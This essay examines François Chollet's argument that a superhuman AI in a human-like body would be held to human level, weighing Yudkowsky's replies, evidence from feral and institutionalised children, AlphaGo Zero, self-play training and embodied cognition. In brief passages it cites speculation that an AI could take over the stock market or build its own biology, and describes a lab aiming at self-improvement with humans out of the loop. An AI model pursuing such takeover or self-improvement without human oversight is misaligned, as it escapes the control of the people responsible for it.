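# Would a human-like body limit a superhuman AI?

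## What is the argument that a human body would hold a superhuman mind to human level?

A superhuman AI is one that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A human-like body here means a single body with roughly human senses, hands and voice that moves at human speed and has to rest. In 2017, the AI researcher François Chollet considered what a superhuman AI would achieve in such a body. He concluded that it would probably achieve about as much as a smart person, and more broadly that improving an AI's mind would not by itself give it extraordinary power.

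Chollet published the essay in November 2017, when he was an engineer at Google and had already written Keras, a popular library for building neural networks. He first titled it "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" and later softened "impossibility" to "implausibility".

The intelligence explosion is a hypothesised process in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating rate. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed it in 1965. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts his reasoning that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human intellectually could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. According to the philosopher David Thorstad, the hypothesis has two parts: artificial agents gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, and their intelligence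 then grows at an accelerating rate until it exceeds that of their makers by orders of magnitude. Chollet denies both in the 2017 essay. He argues that a single AI, like a single person, could not build an AI greater than itself, and that improvement comes from civilisation as a whole, to which AIs will contribute, at a roughly linear pace. The hypothesis has since gained prominent adherents. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off such an explosion.

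### The argument step by step

The fullest answer to the essay is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (December 2017), which goes through Chollet's text almost line by line. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In the central passage, as Yudkowsky quotes it, Chollet says that even a smart human who grows up in the jungle is no more than an ape without fur. He argues that an AI with a superhuman brain and a human body in today's world "would likely not develop greater capabilities than a smart contemporary human". If it could, he says, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be solving the major outstanding problems.

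With the supporting passages filled in, the argument has five steps:

1. Intelligence arises from a brain, a body, an environment and a culture acting together.
2. A human who grows up without society does not reach ordinary human ability, however good the brain.
3. By analogy, a superhuman brain in a human body, in today's world, would reach about what a smart person reaches.
4. If it could reach much more, the people with the highest IQs would already show proportionally exceptional attainment, and they do not.
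5. So improving the brain alone does not raise capability much.

The argument depends mainly on step 3. Chollet supports it with the jungle analogy and with the observation about IQ in step 4, which would count in favour of step 3 even if the analogy failed.

Chollet illustrates the steps with two images. In the first, he imagines a newly made human brain in the body of an octopus on the sea floor, and doubts that it would learn to use its eight limbs or survive more than a few days. He points out that a human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head, and that it needs these to take control of a human body. The image supports step 1 by suggesting that a brain that works well in one body may be useless in another.

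The second image is a factory. Chollet writes that tuning the brain does not make an agent more intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not raise a factory's output, because mind, senses, limbs and surroundings have to improve together. The argument relies on the idea of a bottleneck, the slowest part of a process, which limits the whole however much the other parts improve. But if the belt is the slowest stage, speeding it up does raise output, until the next-slowest stage becomes the limit. The comparison illustrates what happens if the brain is not the bottleneck, but does not establish whether it is.

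### Three limits in one argument

"Held to human level" can mean at least three things here, and Chollet moves between them without marking the change.

The first limit is on how a mind develops. A brain needs experience, teaching and perhaps a particular kind of body to become intelligent. The second is on what a single body can take in and do once the mind has developed, such as how fast it can read, how many conversations it can hold and how much its hands can build in a day. The third comes from the surrounding world and applies to anyone acting in it. Experiments take time, other people have to agree, and some problems can't be solved until others have been.

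The jungle example belongs to the first of these, which concerns culture. A child who grows up without society has an ordinary human body but lacks other people, their language and their accumulated knowledge (though the evidence on such children has its own difficulties). The comparison therefore leaves out the culture that the AI in Chollet's thought experiment would have, since he places it "in our modern world", with schools, libraries and colleagues available.

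Chollet also describes a person of high potential 10,000 years ago, who would have spoken one language of perhaps a few thousand words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. A more charitable reading of the argument treats the jungle and the Stone Age as points on a scale. On this reading, a modern brain in poor surroundings performs at the level of those surroundings, so a superhuman brain in human surroundings would perform at human level. The body matters because it helps to keep the surroundings human.

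That version is better, but it also has a gap. Deprivation shows that culture is necessary, not that it sets a ceiling. Similarly, a plant dies without water, but water alone doesn't determine how tall a well-watered plant grows. To show that culture does set a ceiling, Chollet needs evidence that better brains in the same culture achieve little more, so he uses the observation about IQ.

Chollet offers almost no argument that having only one body's eyes and hands would limit a superhuman mind, although the title of the thought experiment suggests this limit. He doesn't estimate how much a fast mind could do through a slow body.

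Some of the blurring comes from the word "intelligence", which in ordinary technical use means the ability to learn, predict and solve problems across many situations. Capability is what an agent can get done in the world, which depends on its intelligence and also on its body, tools, resources and surroundings. A physicist in a prison cell loses most of her capability but none of her intelligence. Chollet's central sentence is about capabilities, while the sentences around it are about intelligence. He came close to drawing this distinction in his first interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, episode 38 according to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary. In an excerpt, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he separates "potential intelligence", meaning the performance of the brain, from the intelligence that a person expresses by meeting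 a great problem at the right time. He suggests that Einstein might have missed his problem and remained a patent clerk, and that many people today are geniuses nobody will ever hear of.

If that is right, the point concerns capability and the world. It gives no reason to think that a superhuman brain would be less intelligent in a human body than elsewhere. The example of the patent clerk also can't settle whether a much better mind would be much better at finding its problem.

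### The replies

Yudkowsky answers the developmental limit by arguing that the needs of human brains are an accident of human evolution. Human children have always grown up among other humans, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without them. Similarly, the visual cortex develops badly without light, but a species that often grew up in darkness could probably have evolved one that did not need it. The fact that human brains evolved with these needs therefore doesn't show whether an engineer could build a mind without them.

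Yudkowsky analyses the octopus example using Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting flips of a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next flip as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). He compares it with a predictor that always answers 0.73 and cannot learn. The part of the human brain that controls movement might be like the fixed predictor, in which case it could never learn to control an octopus body. Or it might be like a Laplace predictor that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. This predictor also begins at 73/100, or 0.73, so the two are indistinguishable at first, but it revises its estimate as it sees more flips. After a thousand flips of a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time, its estimate falls to about 0.13, and it continues to fall with further flips.

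It is an empirical question which of them the human motor cortex resembles, and Yudkowsky doubts the answer matters much. People learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, though evolution did not prepare them for either, and he expects that a person at a console would learn to steer an octopus-like robot. Chollet has shown that an AI would need some experience to master a strange body, but that might take only three days. He has not shown that it would take long enough to slow the AI down appreciably.

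The same formula helps answer a more abstract claim behind step 1, Chollet's view that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable world, including those in which the past carries no information about the future. In a world with regularities, Laplace's rule works for many more coins than the fixed predictor does, and a human can spot patterns that Laplace's rule misses, such as strictly alternating heads and tails. That seems enough to show that "more general" is meaningful, though not how much capability each increase in generality adds.

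Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, without records of human games, and came to play far better than any human. No human could have reinvented the game's accumulated strategy alone and then beaten the masters. So at least one artificial mind didn't need the culture that human players rely on, and wasn't limited to the best human performance. This seriously weakens the jungle analogy and step 4. It barely affects the argument that the world sets a limit, because Go has fixed rules and a computer can easily play out millions of games, which nobody can do with medicine or politics.

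Against step 4, he adds that the smartest humans never had brains a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than normal. Differences in intelligence among people are tiny compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees, and the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket was no evidence about whether humans could land on the Moon.

The essay was also discussed on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, under the title *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*. One participant parodied the conveyor belt argument, saying that by the same logic a faster processor could not speed up a computer unless its owner also bought a better keyboard and mouse. This objection holds for a long calculation but not for typing, where a faster processor helps little. Another participant saw a tension between the octopus and jungle examples. The octopus example relied on much of the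 human mind being built in, but if a child without culture turns out so differently from other children, much of it cannot be. A third, who criticized nearly everything else in the essay, thought the closing section on bottlenecks contained its only valid argument and credited the economist Robin Hanson with having made it years earlier.

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, expected to dislike Chollet's essay but agreed with parts of it. He grants that people who changed the course of history seldom did so by intelligence alone, and mentions the sad story of William James Sidis, a prodigy. But he thinks that a simulated population of even average humans, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up scientific discovery. He expects future progress to come mainly from people using their tools to build better tools, which is close to Chollet's picture of a civilisation that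 improves itself. They differ over the rate of progress. Barak, unlike Chollet, holds that science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more science.

### If the AI has no human body

The most natural reply to this argument is that nobody has to put an AI in a human body. Yudkowsky makes this reply through rhetorical questions, suggesting that an AI could absorb the internet, take over the stock market, or work out how proteins fold and build its own biology. He also suggests that it could make use of thinking a million times faster than a human.

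The objection that real AIs will not have human bodies does not refute step 3. Chollet claims only that *if* a superhuman brain sits in a human body, it achieves about what a smart person achieves, and that could be true even if real AIs have no such body. The objection does weaken the inference from step 3 to step 5, because Chollet draws a conclusion about AI in general from a case that need not arise. An AI that runs on many computers at once is not limited to one pair of hands. Whether the world would still hold it back is a separate question, which each side has to argue without relying on the body.

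Chollet makes such an argument in another excerpt from his talks with Fridman, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*. He says that self-improvement is real but that "exponential progress triggers exponential friction". He imagines a device that measures its own acceleration and adds more in proportion. If dropped into the air, it still reaches a top speed because drag rises with speed, and without drag, something else would limit it. His real-world example is science, which he argues makes roughly linear progress despite using exponentially growing numbers of researchers and amounts of computing power. He cites work by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of discoveries over the past century or more and found that the ratings stayed flat over time across disciplines. Chollet calls the extension to AI his intuition and doesn't claim to have proved it.

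Yudkowsky concedes much of the recent record in physics and medicine but blames human institutions for it. He flatly rejects the claim that self-improving systems grow linearly in general, and points to the growth of the world economy. Some of the friction Chollet describes comes from the limits of human minds, since researchers must spend years absorbing what others know and lose time communicating with one another. An AI that can pass its knowledge to its copies might avoid many of these delays. Chollet also notes that experiments grow more expensive as the easy ones run out, which would slow any researcher, human or AI.

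By late 2026 some measurements bore on the dispute, all of them of AI without a body. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quotes a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty", as Salvaggio notes, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sceptics replied that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster. If METR's estimate is roughly right, it counts against Chollet's 2017 statement that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI, but it does not establish an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to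 improve AI, but calculates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His argument descends from Chollet's argument about bottlenecks and does not rely on the human body.

### What Chollet has said since

In his second interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *François Chollet* (2020), Chollet traced his view of the mind to Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who held that children construct their intelligence in stages. He suggested that people think in terms of space and physical action before they think in words, and that babies probably think largely in the actions they have seen or can perform. In his view, language comes later, as a kind of operating system on top. These remarks develop the first of the three limits, on how a mind forms, but have little bearing on what a finished mind could do.

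By June 2024, François Chollet's emphasis had shifted. On Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, he defined intelligence as the ability to pick up new skills and handle unfamiliar situations. He described it as a conversion ratio, meaning how well a system turns past experience and innate knowledge into competence in new situations. A system can have a high ratio before it has accomplished anything, which brings his usage closer to that of his critics.

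Carroll asked Chollet about an AI that programs a smarter AI. Chollet rejected the idea, but for new reasons. He argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could only recombine programs from their training data, and that even good software engineers, who do solve novel problems, cannot invent a general intelligence. He added that an automated search through possible designs would waste computing power on coming up with ideas, which humans already do efficiently. He did not mention the superhuman brain in a human body. Asked whether people could in principle write programs as smart as themselves, he answered "In principle, sure."

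His newer statements are similar. In one from October 2025, collected on Simon Willison's weblog, he said that people have to invent a concept for themselves in some capacity to understand it, since passive consumption produces no understanding. That fits the idea of a mind that develops through activity, though the activity need not be bodily. In 2026 he launched ARC-AGI-3, the latest of his tests of how AI systems cope with novelty. Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* reported that at the launch humans could master it and most AI systems could not. This is a criticism of particular machines and does not imply a limit on better ones.

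It is therefore unclear whether Chollet would still defend the sentence about the human body. He continued to reject a runaway loop until at least 2024, but on grounds that would apply equally to an AI in a data centre. An undated, machine-made summary by Summify says the aims of Ndea, the laboratory he has since founded, include recursive self-improvement with humans removed from the loop. If the summary is accurate, he is now trying to build something he considered impossible in 2017, when he wrote that future superhuman AIs would be no more able to develop an AI greater than themselves "than any of us can".

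## What does a human raised without society show?

Step 2 of Chollet's argument is that a human who grows up without society does not reach ordinary human ability. In a passage that MIRI reproduces, he concedes that the evidence is scarce but says that feral children, who live from an early age without human contact, "become effectively animals" and can no longer acquire language or human behaviour when they return. This belief is much older than the AI debate. In 1801 the French physician Jean Itard wrote that without civilisation man would be one of the weakest and least intelligent of animals. He called this a common claim that nobody had yet rigorously proved, and he hoped to learn from a single pupil how much a person owes to education.

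### Victor and Genie

Three hunters caught the boy in the woods of southern France in about 1799, when he was eleven or twelve. He escaped, wandered through the winter and then walked into a house of his own accord. Itard named him Victor, taught him for about five years and described him in two reports, collected in *Mémoire et rapport sur Victor de l’Aveyron* (2011). At first, Victor rocked back and forth, bit the people who looked after him and made only a guttural sound. He couldn't open a door or climb on a chair to reach food. He barely reacted when Itard fired a pistol twice beside him, but he always turned at the sound of a nut.

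Victor later learned a good deal, almost all of it in writing. At first he took "book" to mean only the book in his room, then for a while applied it to newspapers and registers too. He learned "large" and "small" from two books and immediately used them correctly for two nails. When one of Itard's exercises happened to produce the instruction to tear a stone, he fetched a hammer and broke the stone. When he had nothing to hold his chalk, he made a holder from a larding needle and some thread. He could eventually write words from memory to ask for what he wanted. But he hardly spoke beyond *lait* ("milk") and *Oh Dieu*, and Itard concluded that his education would always be incomplete.

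Genie, born in California in 1957, is the best-known modern case. From the age of about 20 months, her father kept her in a locked room, usually strapped to a child's toilet or bound in a crib. He forbade anyone to interact with her and left her severely malnourished. When the authorities found her in 1970, she was 13 and had no first language. She later learned many words and began to combine them, but Susan Curtiss, the linguist who studied her most closely, reported that her grammar stayed rudimentary. However, *Contradictions and Unanswered Questions in the Genie Case* (1995), a peer-reviewed critique, points to serious discrepancies in the accounts of her language.

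Neither child shows clearly what growing up without society does by itself. Genie suffered abuse, hunger and confinement as well as silence, and the people who studied her disagreed about whether she had been disabled from birth. Philippe Pinel, a leading authority on mental illness, compared Victor with children at the Bicêtre hospital whom he considered incurable, and found no difference. The psychologist Uta Frith has more recently suggested that Victor was autistic. A participant in the discussion of *How Smart Are Humans?*, an online essay on the gap between humans and animals, points out that caretakers of severely neglected children say they treated the children that way because they were already nonverbal. If that is true, the disability may have caused the isolation.

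Itard calculated that Victor had spent about seven years alone, beginning at the age of four or five. His evidence was Victor's 23 scars, habits such as sniffing everything, and a sighting of the boy more than five years earlier. He therefore rejected the view that Victor was a disabled child who had recently been abandoned. On Itard's account, Victor had spent his first years among people and had probably known a few words, although the journalist John Last describes him in *What Feral Children Can Teach Us About AI* as completely untouched by civilisation.

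Serge Aroles, a French surgeon who searched archives for every feral child reported between 1304 and 1954, accepted only one case as authentic, that of Marie-Angélique Le Blanc. She lived wild from about the age of nine to nineteen and later learned to read and write. She had presumably learned a language before she entered the forest, so her recovery doesn't show what a child without any early society could do, but it is evidence against the idea that ten years in the wild turn a person into an animal. Aroles did not accept Victor's case, and he attributes Victor's scars to abuse by the people who raised him.

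### What the Romanian orphanages showed

Much better evidence comes from children who had food and shelter but little individual care. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox, Charles Zeanah and colleagues studied 136 children aged 6 to 31 months who lived in six Romanian institutions. They randomly assigned half to foster families and left the rest in their usual care. They also followed 72 children who had never lived in an institution.

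At four and a half, the institutional group had an average IQ of 73, the foster group 81 and the family-raised group 109. Because children were randomly assigned to foster care, earlier disability can't easily explain the eight-point difference between the first two groups. It could explain part of the much larger gap between those groups and the family-raised children, who weren't randomly assigned.

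Children placed in foster families earlier tended to do better. At 42 months, those placed before 18 months averaged 94 on a test of development, against 80 for those placed after 30 months. The researchers did not randomise the age of placement, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main one. Some of the benefit of foster care lasted, as the foster group still had a cognitive advantage at age 18.

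The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 Romanian children whom families in Britain adopted before the age of three and a half. Most had come from institutions. Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reported in 2017 that those who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as 52 children adopted within Britain. Those who had spent longer in one had more problems with attention and social behaviour, and many of these problems continued into adulthood. More of them had an IQ below 80 at ages 6 and 11, but that difference had disappeared by their early twenties. About one in five of this group had no significant problems at any assessment.

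So early deprivation harms the mind, sometimes permanently, but Chollet's claim that such children can no longer recover is too strong. These children were never wholly without society, because they heard speech and had caregivers, though too few. Many were also badly malnourished. The studies therefore measure the effects of a poor upbringing and give only indirect evidence about the effects of having no upbringing at all.

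Language depends on early experience more clearly than general reasoning does. *Critical Period in Language Development* defines a critical period as a stage of maturation when an organism is especially sensitive to the outside stimuli it needs to develop a skill fully. Deaf people from hearing families provide a fairer test than Genie, since many of them encounter their first full language late without being neglected. Elissa Newport and Ted Supalla tested deaf adults who had used American Sign Language for decades. Those who started after 12 made more grammatical errors than those who started at four to six, who made more than native signers. Grammatical accuracy declined gradually with starting age, and the late starters still had a usable language. Susan Schaller even taught signs to a 27-year-old deaf man who had never had a language.

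### How much ability people borrow from one another

Adults with an ordinary upbringing also depend on what others worked out before them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collects examples in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In one, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in 1861 at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They ate nardoo, a fern, as the Yandruwandha did, but apparently skipped part of the preparation. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and this probably helped to kill them. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

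Henrich also discusses Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, in which all 129 men died after ice trapped their ships near King William Island in 1846. Inuit families had lived in the area for generations. The comparison is a little unfair, because a hundred sailors need more game than a small hunting band. But half a century later, Roald Amundsen learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and his whole crew survived two winters on the same island.

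These cases support cultural learning, in which people acquire skills from others instead of by discovery alone. They also suggest that a superhuman AI would lack some local knowledge on its first day in an unfamiliar place, but we can't infer from them how long that would last. Burke and Wills were starving and had weeks to solve a chemistry problem they didn't know they had, whereas the AI in Chollet's thought experiment could ask the people around it.

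Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tested the role of social learning more directly by giving the same physical and social tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing tools. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following someone's gaze and understanding what somebody intended.

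| | Physical tasks (correct) | Social tasks (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | about a third |
| Orangutans | 59% | about a third |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved a special ability to learn from others, which lets them build other abilities. Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the children were tested by an adult of their own species, often with a parent nearby, whereas the apes were tested by a human. That could explain some of the gap in social skills. But toddlers were also no better than chimpanzees at physical problems, which is the striking result for Chollet's purposes, and the objection doesn't affect it. A good share of the adult human advantage must therefore develop later, with the help of other people.

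But the same finding also counts against him. If culture alone explained human abilities, a chimpanzee raised in a human home should develop like a child. Winthrop and Luella Kellogg tested this in 1931 by raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son Donald for nine months, treating the two as alike as they could. Gua was ahead at first in climbing and in obeying simple instructions, but she never began to talk, and Donald started to copy her food calls. Her failure to talk is weak evidence by itself, because a chimpanzee's vocal tract is poorly suited to speech. Later researchers avoided this difficulty by teaching apes signs, and the apes learned vocabulary but nothing like a child's grammar. Since the apes' upbringing was roughly the same as a child's, the enormous gap in results came from the difference in brains.

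### A language without teachers

Until the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua lived among hearing relatives and communicated through gestures invented at home. In 1977 a special school in Managua brought about 50 deaf children together, and by the early 1980s several hundred attended it and a related vocational school. The teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish and lip-reading, with little success. Outside lessons, the children pooled their gestures and over the following years turned them into what is now Nicaraguan Sign Language.

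*Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek, 2004) describes a study in which Nicaraguan signers retold a cartoon where a cat rolls down a hill. When Nicaraguans who can hear gesture while talking, they show the rolling and the descent in one movement, and the oldest signers mostly did the same. Signers who had joined the community later tended to make one sign for rolling and another for going down. They had split the event into parts that could be recombined, as words are in any language. Although they learned to sign from older children, they had not learned this from them.

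Jennie Pyers and Senghas later found that the oldest signers, by then adults, did worse than younger ones at predicting what a person with a mistaken belief would do. The older signers improved over the next two years as they learned more signs for thinking and knowing. A richer shared language seems to have helped them reason about other minds, which supports Chollet's view.

The history of the language is harder for him to explain. Nobody gave these children a grammar, so human brains must be able to supply much of one. The children did need each other, since a deaf child alone in a hearing family develops gestures with some structure but not a full language. People may therefore need partners and time from society more than a finished culture. The younger signers also went beyond the only signing they had to learn from, which could not have happened if people could only absorb what their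 surroundings contained.

### Why the need may be peculiar to humans

In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky replies to the jungle example by arguing that development can evolve to rely on anything that is always present. If light reaches the eyes of every young animal, a gene can use light to help wire the brain without doing harm, and a gene that would do the wiring in darkness brings no benefit. Over many generations, development comes to rely on light. Other people have been just as constant a part of human childhood, so it would not be surprising if the brain built its basic control of thinking from material they supply.

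The visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, needs light to develop, but it also contains a lot of inherited machinery for seeing. So even when a brain needs something from its surroundings to develop, the surroundings may not contain most of the information, and genes might have been able to carry it. Yudkowsky suggests that in a species that often grew up in darkness, the retina might have evolved to send the brain simple made-up shapes to practise on. Something similar does happen in young mammals. Before their eyes open, their retinas produce waves of activity without any light, and these help to organise the visual system.

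A rough comparison of two bird species supports the same reasoning, that animals come to need the company they can rely on having. A male white-crowned sparrow normally hears adults of its own kind, and it sings abnormally if it grows up alone. Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in the nests of other species, so a young cowbird can't count on hearing cowbirds. Male cowbirds that grow up alone still produce songs that females respond to.

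Finally, Yudkowsky argues that a designer might produce a mind that develops alone, even if evolution never could have. No animal has steel bones or wheels, because no series of small improvements leads to them, but engineers build with both steel and wheels. An early start may also be less necessary than it seems. A participant in the discussion of *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that gene therapy let monkeys see an additional colour after they had developed, and that their brains learned to use it.

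None of this shows that anyone can build a capable mind without culture. Most AI developers have not tried, and have instead given their systems more culture than any child receives.

### Text in place of an upbringing

A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a collection of human writing. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which is more than 100,000 times as much language. By this measure, current systems learn far less from each sentence than children do, but their exposure to so much human writing makes them very different from a child raised without society.

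Text leaves out part of culture, as the nardoo case illustrates. People often follow a procedure correctly without knowing which step matters, and many procedures are never written down. Reading also does not include a teacher who watches the learner and corrects mistakes, although developers add some of this afterwards by having people or other models rate the system's answers. The next section discusses whether words can have their full meaning for a system without a body.

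A model trained on human work can outperform the people who produced it, even though it also learns from their mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess model only on games between players rated up to 1,000, which is a beginner's level, and it reached a rating of about 1,500. This happens because weak players make different mistakes. Many of those mistakes cancel out when the model chooses the move to which it assigns the highest probability, much as they do when a crowd votes. However, a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly surpass them, apparently because their games were less varied. Averaging also can't produce a move that none of the players would consider.

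An AI also needs this upbringing only once, because developers can copy a trained model in full, along with everything it has learned. Every human child has to start again, and a great scientist can't be sure of training even one student to the same level. One participant in the discussion of *How Smart Are Humans?* concludes that if humans owe their position to passing on knowledge, AI should gain a larger advantage from doing the same, because copying loses nothing. Chollet's emphasis on culture would then count against his conclusion.

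### AlphaGo Zero

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind explained how AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample, taught itself, starting with the rules of Go and random play. For any position, its neural network assigned a probability to each possible move and estimated who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to explore about 1,600 continuations. This search produced new move probabilities that were usually better than the network's first guess.

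At the end of each game, the program recorded the result *z*, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network to make the following quantity smaller, along with a minor penalty for large weights:

(*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p*

The first part brings the estimate of the winner closer to the real result. The second brings the network's predicted moves closer to those the search favored. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to learn from.

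After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. During training, it rediscovered standard sequences that human players had developed over centuries, and later dropped some of them for sequences of its own. A similar network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within a day.

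But Go suits this method unusually well. Its fixed rules allow millions of practice games, and every game ends with an undisputed score. The program's speed is also a little misleading, because a person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million. And the program inherited its search method and network structure from its human designers.

Yudkowsky anticipates part of this objection. He asks why general reasoning should be different, given that human civilisation "taught itself by a certain sort of self-play" and had no aliens to learn from. This seems right as an argument that such learning is possible, but it is much weaker as an argument about speed, because civilisation had to test its ideas against the world and took thousands of years to do so.

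Self-taught programs have also turned out to have weaknesses that their results did not reveal. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program that learns mainly from self-play. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Its main strategy was to let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring, and KataGo responded too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games with it, without a computer's help during play. Some of the researchers later tried several defences, but newly trained opponents beat all of them.

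KataGo remains far better than people at ordinary Go, but its losses show that practising against oneself can leave gaps in positions that rarely come up in such practice, and that a person may easily spot these gaps. Playing varied opponents might have exposed them sooner. This supports a role for culture, or at least for contact with others, even in a mind that can learn without teachers.

### Learning without human data outside games

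Since 2025, several groups have tried to apply this method to mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers, without first giving the model worked examples of human reasoning. Its score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. But people had written the problems, and the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text.

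*Absolute Zero* (Andrew Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removed the human problems as well. Its model invented small programming tasks and tried to solve them, and a computer ran the code to check the results. The model improved by about ten percentage points on average across tests of coding and mathematics, with no further human examples. In *R-Zero* (Chengsong Huang and colleagues, 2025), one copy of a model set mathematics questions for another, and the system treated the solver's most common answer as correct. The solver improved, but as the questions became harder, the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent in three rounds. Without a reliable outside check, such a system can start to learn its own mistakes.

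In all three cases, the model learned from the culture in its training text before it worked without human help. This looks more like an educated adult who then does research than like a child in the forest. Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI will have to learn mostly from its own actions, scored by real-world measurements, if it is to go far beyond what people know. The results above don't yet show that their proposal works where feedback is slow or ambiguous.

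### Does culture set a ceiling?

*How Smart Are Humans?* defends the analogy better than Chollet does. It suggests that people may be only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, perhaps one and a half times, and that language accounts for most of the remaining difference in ability. Feral children, who lack language, would then perform much like animals. If acquiring language was a one-time gain, a better brain could not repeat it, and the gap between apes and humans would be a poor guide to the gap between humans and AI.

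The author admits that the evidence from feral children is thin, and other participants challenge the comparison itself. One points out that people stand out for how much they can do with the right training. By that standard, an untrained human is weak evidence about human intelligence, and the Kelloggs' experiment is more informative than Victor. Language may still have been a unique step. But the author concludes from this that AI would probably pass the level of a smart person and end up "quite a bit more intelligent than humans", more like a genius than a god.

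Human history makes it hard to argue that a mind can't go beyond the culture it learns from, because people added everything in that culture. A superhuman AI in a human body might depend on schools and books as much as a child does and still add more to that culture than any person has.

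## Does a mind need a body to become intelligent?

Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body as well as on society, and many cognitive scientists agree. Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on a body that senses and acts in the physical world, so a brain alone could not think as well.

### The case for the body

The roboticist Rodney Brooks came to this view by building machines. Most robots of the 1980s made an internal map of their surroundings and used it to plan before they moved, which was slow and often failed outside a tidy laboratory. Brooks instead gave his robots layers of simple behaviour that each connected the sensors fairly directly to the motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a higher one sent it towards distant places. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he defended this approach by noting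 that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that move and sense their surroundings well, whereas writing and expert knowledge appeared within the last few thousand. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can perceive and act.

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that an animal's body settles which features of the world matter to it, and that the animal discovers those features by acting. They denied that the mind's main job is to build an accurate picture of a world that exists independently of it. One of their examples is colour. Pigeons have more types of colour receptor than people do, and probably sort the world into colours that people can't imagine. If they are right, giving a bodiless mind more information would not be enough, because nothing would settle which distinctions it should draw.

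In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) applies these ideas to modern AI. She lists four fallacies that make AI researchers overconfident, and the fourth is that intelligence is all in the brain. She compares deep neural networks to a brain in a vat, since they take in data passively and have no body with which to act on the world. Her evidence is that the brain structures that control thinking are richly connected to those that control sensing and movement, and that people routinely describe abstract things in physical terms (they "grasp" an idea, for example). She also says it is "not at all clear" that intelligence can be separated from emotion, a sense of self and common sense.

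Most of this evidence concerns how human minds came about. We would expect close links between thinking and movement in an organ that evolved to steer a body, whether or not thinking needs them. Brooks's timeline has a similar weakness, because it measures how hard each ability was for evolution, and computers acquired these abilities in a different order. Mitchell discusses Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it is easier to make machines play checkers at an adult level than to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. She uses it to show how much unconscious skill people overlook, but it also shows that machines can do some kinds of reasoning without that skill.

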